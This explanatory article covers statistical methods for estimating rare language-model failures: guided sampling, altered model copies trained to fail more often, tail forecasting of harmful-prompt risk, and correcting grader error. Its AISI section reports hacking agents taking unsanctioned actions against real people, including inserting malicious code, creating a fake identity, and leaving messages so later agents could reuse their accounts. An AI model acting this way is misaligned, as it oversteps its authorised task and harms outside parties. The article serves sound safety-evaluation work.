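In the sugar-and-water example, the value 1 starts with a probability of 6.7% and accounts for 86% of failures. If every batch reproduced that share exactly, the value's probability would rise to 14.6% after one round and 58% after ten.

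The method treats the variables as independent. If a model failed on 35 × 43 and 20 × 17, the proposal would also draw 35 × 17 and 20 × 43 more often, which would waste some of the sample. The method also needs failures to learn from. With batches of 10,000 and a failure rate of one in 100,000, there is a 37% chance that all ten rounds contain no failures, which leaves the proposal no better than random sampling.

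Kim and colleagues aim for a proposal proportional to P × f, where P is a problem's ordinary probability and f is the probability that the model fails on it. They say this proposal gives the lowest variance, but that is true only if the model always or never fails on each problem. Otherwise the best proposal is proportional to P × √f, as in DeepMind's humanoid study. Voting pushes failure probabilities toward 0 or 1. If a model gives the same wrong answer 20% of the time, a vote of 16 is wrong or tied only 0.7% of the time, but if it gives that answer 80% of the time, the vote fails 99.9% of the time. This may be one reason the savings generally grew with the number of votes.

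### What the maths tests saved

The table shows results for the largest number of votes with each model. The reported saving is the number of random draws divided by the number of guided draws that give an equally narrow interval. The last column is calculated from the published 99% intervals at a million draws.

| Model and template | Failure rate | Reported saving | Saving implied at a million draws |
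|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fish length | 0.061% | 16-fold | 18-fold |
| Qwen, harvest | 0.31% | 17-fold | 17-fold |
| gpt-oss, fish length | 0.017% | 3.6-fold | 8-fold |
| gpt-oss, objects on trays | 0.11% | 4.6-fold | 5-fold |
| Gemini, fish length | 0.033% | 5.3-fold | 8-fold |
| Gemini, harvest | 0.095% | 156-fold | 34-fold |
| Gemini, popcorn | 2.6% | none | 1.1-fold |

The 156-fold saving is an outlier. The reported figures also come from the best combinations of batch size and final sample size, so a tester who has to choose these in advance would probably save less. For most templates, a 2- to 20-fold saving seems a fair expectation. When failures are common and spread out, as with Gemini on the popcorn template, the method saves almost nothing.

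Despite the study's title, none of the nonzero failure rates measured is low enough for five nines (99.999% reliability). The lowest is 0.017%, or about one failure in 5,900. Several combinations of model and template had no failures, and for these Kim and colleagues give an upper bound on the failure rate of 0.00053%, based on a million draws.

That bound is probably too low, because the draws reuse stored answers. To save computation, Kim and colleagues generated 16 to 40 answers per problem once, then drew every vote from them. The 40 answers per problem for gpt-oss are enough for only about half a million separate votes of eight, and a sample of that size would double the bound. Their check that 99% intervals have 99% coverage used the same stored answers, so it doesn't account for any error from having so few per problem.

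The models' ranking also changed between templates. With 16 votes, gpt-oss failed about half as often as Qwen on the fish template and slightly less often than Gemini. On a template about dice, gpt-oss failed on 2.6% of problems and Gemini on 0.34%. A single reliability figure for "school maths" would depend on how many problems of each kind the tester included.

### An altered copy of the model as the proposal

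Most prompts have no list of variables to adjust, and a model can respond to a single prompt in an enormous number of ways. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, keep the prompt fixed and estimate e(x), the chance that the response is unsafe. Their proposal is a copy of the model with slightly changed parameters, which fails much more often. As usual in importance sampling, they weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This weight is easy to compute because the probability of every token is available from both models. However, it is a product over all tokens, so the weights can become very unequal, as they can in the walking robot's long episodes.

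A high failure rate in the altered copy isn't enough. Yang and colleagues show that the squared relative error of the estimate is

[(1 − r) + D] / (rN)

where N is the number of responses drawn from the copy and r is the fraction of the copy's responses that are unsafe. D measures how unevenly the copy has amplified the failures. If a is a response's share of all failures under the original model and b its share under the copy, D is the sum of a²/b over all unsafe responses, minus 1. It is zero when every failure has become more likely by the same factor.

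Suppose the original model fails by writing A with probability 6 in 100 million or B with probability 4 in 100 million. A copy that writes A 30% of the time and B 20% of the time has D = 0 and needs 100 responses for a relative error of 10%. Another copy, which writes A half the time but B only once in 10,000 responses, fails about as often but has a D of about 800 and needs 160,000 responses for the same relative error.

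Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. It is easy to overlook in a small sample, as are the starts that a predictor misses in DeepMind's method. There is a 98.7% chance that B never appears in 128 responses from the uneven copy, and the estimate is then about 40% too low.

### Training the altered copy

To make failures more common without having seen any, Yang and colleagues train a copy of the model to increase a surrogate score that rises smoothly as the model gets closer to failing. If the failure is that a particular word appears, the surrogate is that word's average log-probability across positions. A penalty for moving away from the original model's token probabilities keeps the copy from concentrating on a few responses.

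Each training step samples 128 responses from the current copy, changes its weights to raise the surrogate minus the penalty, and then adjusts the strength of the penalty, increasing it if the importance weights in the batch are too unequal. After 300 steps, the tester draws new responses for the estimate. Yang and colleagues warn that the penalty can't recover a type of failure that the surrogate ignores. For an agent that deletes important data, they suggest a surrogate that rewards the delete command, since every such failure must include it.

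### Tests on events as rare as one in a billion

Tests of the method covered 319 events in two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most events were the appearance of a given token in a response of 10 to 50 tokens. These events are harmless, but their probabilities can be checked using the probability the model assigns to the token at each position in an ordinary response. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, or until the response ends if it never does, gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. Counting appearances instead would take about 100 billion responses to measure a rate of one in a billion with a relative error of 10%.

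An estimate counted as accurate if it was within a factor of ten of the true value, e(x), and the method had to be this accurate in 95% of repetitions. Random sampling needs about 3/e(x) responses to meet this standard, because the main risk is seeing no failures. The table shows some results for GPT-2 Small, and its first row is an average over ten events.

| Event | Probability | Random responses | Responses from the copy | Saving, including training |
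|---|---|---|---|---|
| One given token in 50 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| "the", "was", "connect" in this order | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| The same words in any order | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |
| "a", "the", "king" in this order | 1 in 33,000 | 99,000 | 256 | 1.4-fold |
| "the", "was", "and" in this order | 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 59 times more work |

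Training the copy is worthwhile only for very rare events. In the last row, the copy needed a twelfth as many responses as random sampling, but training it took far more computation than random sampling would have. Words in any order were harder than words in a fixed order, because the copy has to cover every possible order.

The method needed fewer responses than random sampling in 230 of 235 single-token tests. With 128 responses per estimate, 95% of its estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability. These estimates are rough, but random sampling with the same number of responses would almost certainly have given an estimate of zero.

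These savings are much larger than the 34-fold reduction in DeepMind's study, partly because the surrogate used for training was so good: it was the probability of the token that defined the event. Yang and colleagues report from preliminary experiments that errors grow as the surrogate matches the event less closely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) studies harmful responses directly, using a proposal distribution made by steering the model towards them. Yang and colleagues put the saving from this kind of steering at 10- to 20-fold for rates around one in 10,000.

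The estimate also applies to only one prompt. To estimate p, a tester would have to repeat the procedure for a sample of prompts, and making each estimate more precise would not reduce the variation between prompts.

### Forecasting from the ten riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues instead measure the elicitation probability e(x) for a few hundred prompts and extrapolate to forecast the highest value among many thousands. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. They assume that in the tail of the distribution, where n is large, −log Q(n) follows a power law, so it shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

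For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has one above 0.1%. In base 10, −log Q has fallen from 4 to 3, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 2.25 and 1.69, so the forecast is that one prompt in 10,000 has an elicitation probability above 0.56%, and one in 100,000 has one above about 2%.

The assumption comes from extreme value theory, which shows that the highest values of many random quantities follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern for the score −log(−log e(x)) and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. With so few points, small errors can change the forecast substantially. If the value for one prompt in 1,000 were 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for one in 100,000 would fall from 2% to 0.6%.

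They tested the forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful response, which they could compute from the model's token probabilities without sampling.

| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel tail | Average error, log-normal |
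|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold, from 1,000 prompts | factor of 6 | factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 prompts | factor of 20 | factor of 320 |

The log-normal baseline fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary prompts determine the curve's tail. The baseline underestimated the highest elicitation probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

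Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the Gumbel forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value. If that figure and the average error of a factor of 50 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The method gives no interval around a forecast, so it does not show a tester whether that forecast is one of the inaccurate ones.

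The forecasts did worse when the tester had to act on them. In one application, the tester used them to predict which of two models would write the most effective attack prompts for a fixed amount of computation. The predictions were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the true probabilities differed by a factor of more than 100, the predictions were right 79% of the time.

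Sampling adds another error. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues also sampled 100 or 500 responses per prompt and counted those containing a keyword. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have an elicitation probability of 0.5%. With 100 responses each, about 14 prompts will show three or more failures by chance. The ten highest estimates will all be at least 3%, six times the true value, and a line fitted to them will describe a tail of high probabilities that doesn't exist. Sampling new responses to the top prompts would correct this. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using more accurate estimates of elicitation probabilities as inputs to the forecast.

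Extrapolation can't predict a kind of failure that the evaluation prompts give no evidence of. If one prompt in 100,000 triggers a separate fault, the ten riskiest of 1,000 evaluation prompts are unlikely to show any sign of it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation set may be too small to capture the extreme tail. They also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the evaluation prompts, which would not hold if adversaries adapted to the model.

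### Nineteen actions in ten runs

When the model is an agent, a single rollout can contain several failures, so the tester has to decide whether to count failures or the rollouts that contain them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times in July 2026, using seven models and two simulated networks. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. The most serious was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project.

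Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. OpenAI also reports two actions for its model. The table gives the number of affected runs with 95% Wilson intervals.

| | Runs | Affected runs | Share | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
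| All runs | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs gives an average of 0.16 actions per run. This is not a 15.6% probability of failure, because one run can contain several closely related actions. AISI says that most of the 19 came from one sustained line of activity. For example, an agent that creates a fake identity to get its code approved has taken two actions in pursuit of one plan. Dividing the plan into finer steps would give a higher count from the same runs.

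The pooled rate of 8.2% is a proportion of all runs, so it depends on how many runs each model had and doesn't describe any particular model. Mythos 5 had more than a third of the runs. If all seven models had been run equally often and kept their observed rates, the pooled rate would have been 3.4%. Pooling also makes the five models with no affected runs look better tested than they are. They averaged about nine runs each, and with no affected runs in nine, the upper bound on a model's rate is still 28%.

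The interval for Mythos 5 is also too narrow, because its runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them, so one affected run could make another more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. Separate rates for runs with and without this mistake would be more informative than one average.

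Even a perfect interval for Mythos 5 would apply only to this exercise. For a claim about hacking tasks in general, the sample size is the number of tasks, and the exercise had one challenge on two networks. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

### Errors in an automatic grader

AISI used automated scanning and expert analysis to review its 122 runs. Nobody can read a million responses, so large tests rely on an automatic grader, often another language model. When failures are rare, the grader can easily make more mistakes than there are real failures.

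Suppose the true failure rate is one in 10,000 and the grader catches every failure but wrongly flags 0.1% of safe responses. In a million responses, the grader would flag about 100 real failures and about 1,000 safe responses, so the estimated failure rate would be 0.11% instead of 0.01%. Sampling more responses would reduce the random error in this estimate but would not correct the bias from the grader's mistakes.

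In principle, a tester can subtract the errors. If the grader has recall r and false-positive rate f, it flags a fraction rp + f(1 − p) of all responses. Calling this fraction a and solving for p gives

p = (a − f)/(r − f)

This usually doesn't work for rare failures, because it requires a very precise estimate of the false positive rate f. If humans check 20,000 safe responses and find 20 false positives, the estimate of f is 0.1% with a standard error of 0.022 percentage points. The standard error of the estimated failure rate p is then also at least 0.022 points, which is more than twice the true failure rate.

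Checking a random sample of the flagged responses works much better. If humans check 400 of the 1,100 flagged responses and confirm 36 failures, the estimated precision is 9%, with a 95% interval of 6.6% to 12.2%. That corresponds to 72 to 134 real failures in the million responses, or a rate of 0.007% to 0.013%. This interval covers only the error from checking a sample, and doesn't include the variation from generating another million responses, which would contain a somewhat different number of failures.

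To include failures that the grader missed, humans also have to check some unflagged responses. Let N₁ be the number of flagged responses, m₁ the number of these that humans check and h₁ the number they confirm as unsafe. With N₀, m₀ and h₀ for the unflagged responses, the estimate is

p̂ = (N₁h₁/m₁ + N₀h₀/m₀) / (N₁ + N₀)

Failures among the unflagged responses are hard to estimate. If humans check 1,000 of these responses and find no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% at 95% confidence, so the grader could have missed about 3,000 failures. If they find one, it counts as 999 failures and makes the overall estimate eleven times as large. Showing that the grader missed no more than 100 failures would take about 30,000 checks with no failures found. Checking more of the responses that the grader nearly flagged can improve the estimate, provided each checked response is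 weighted by the inverse of its chance of being checked.

The methods for estimating rare failures have mostly avoided this problem. Kim and colleagues could compute the right answer to every maths question, and most of Yang and colleagues' events depend only on which tokens appear. In their test with sampled responses, Jones and colleagues counted any response containing the keyword as a failure, so a refusal that mentioned it would also have counted.

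Importance sampling can also make the errors from an unreliable grader worse. A proposal trained to produce flagged responses may learn to produce harmless ones that the grader wrongly flags, because these are more common than real failures. Humans should therefore check the flagged responses in the guided sample too, starting with those with the largest weights.
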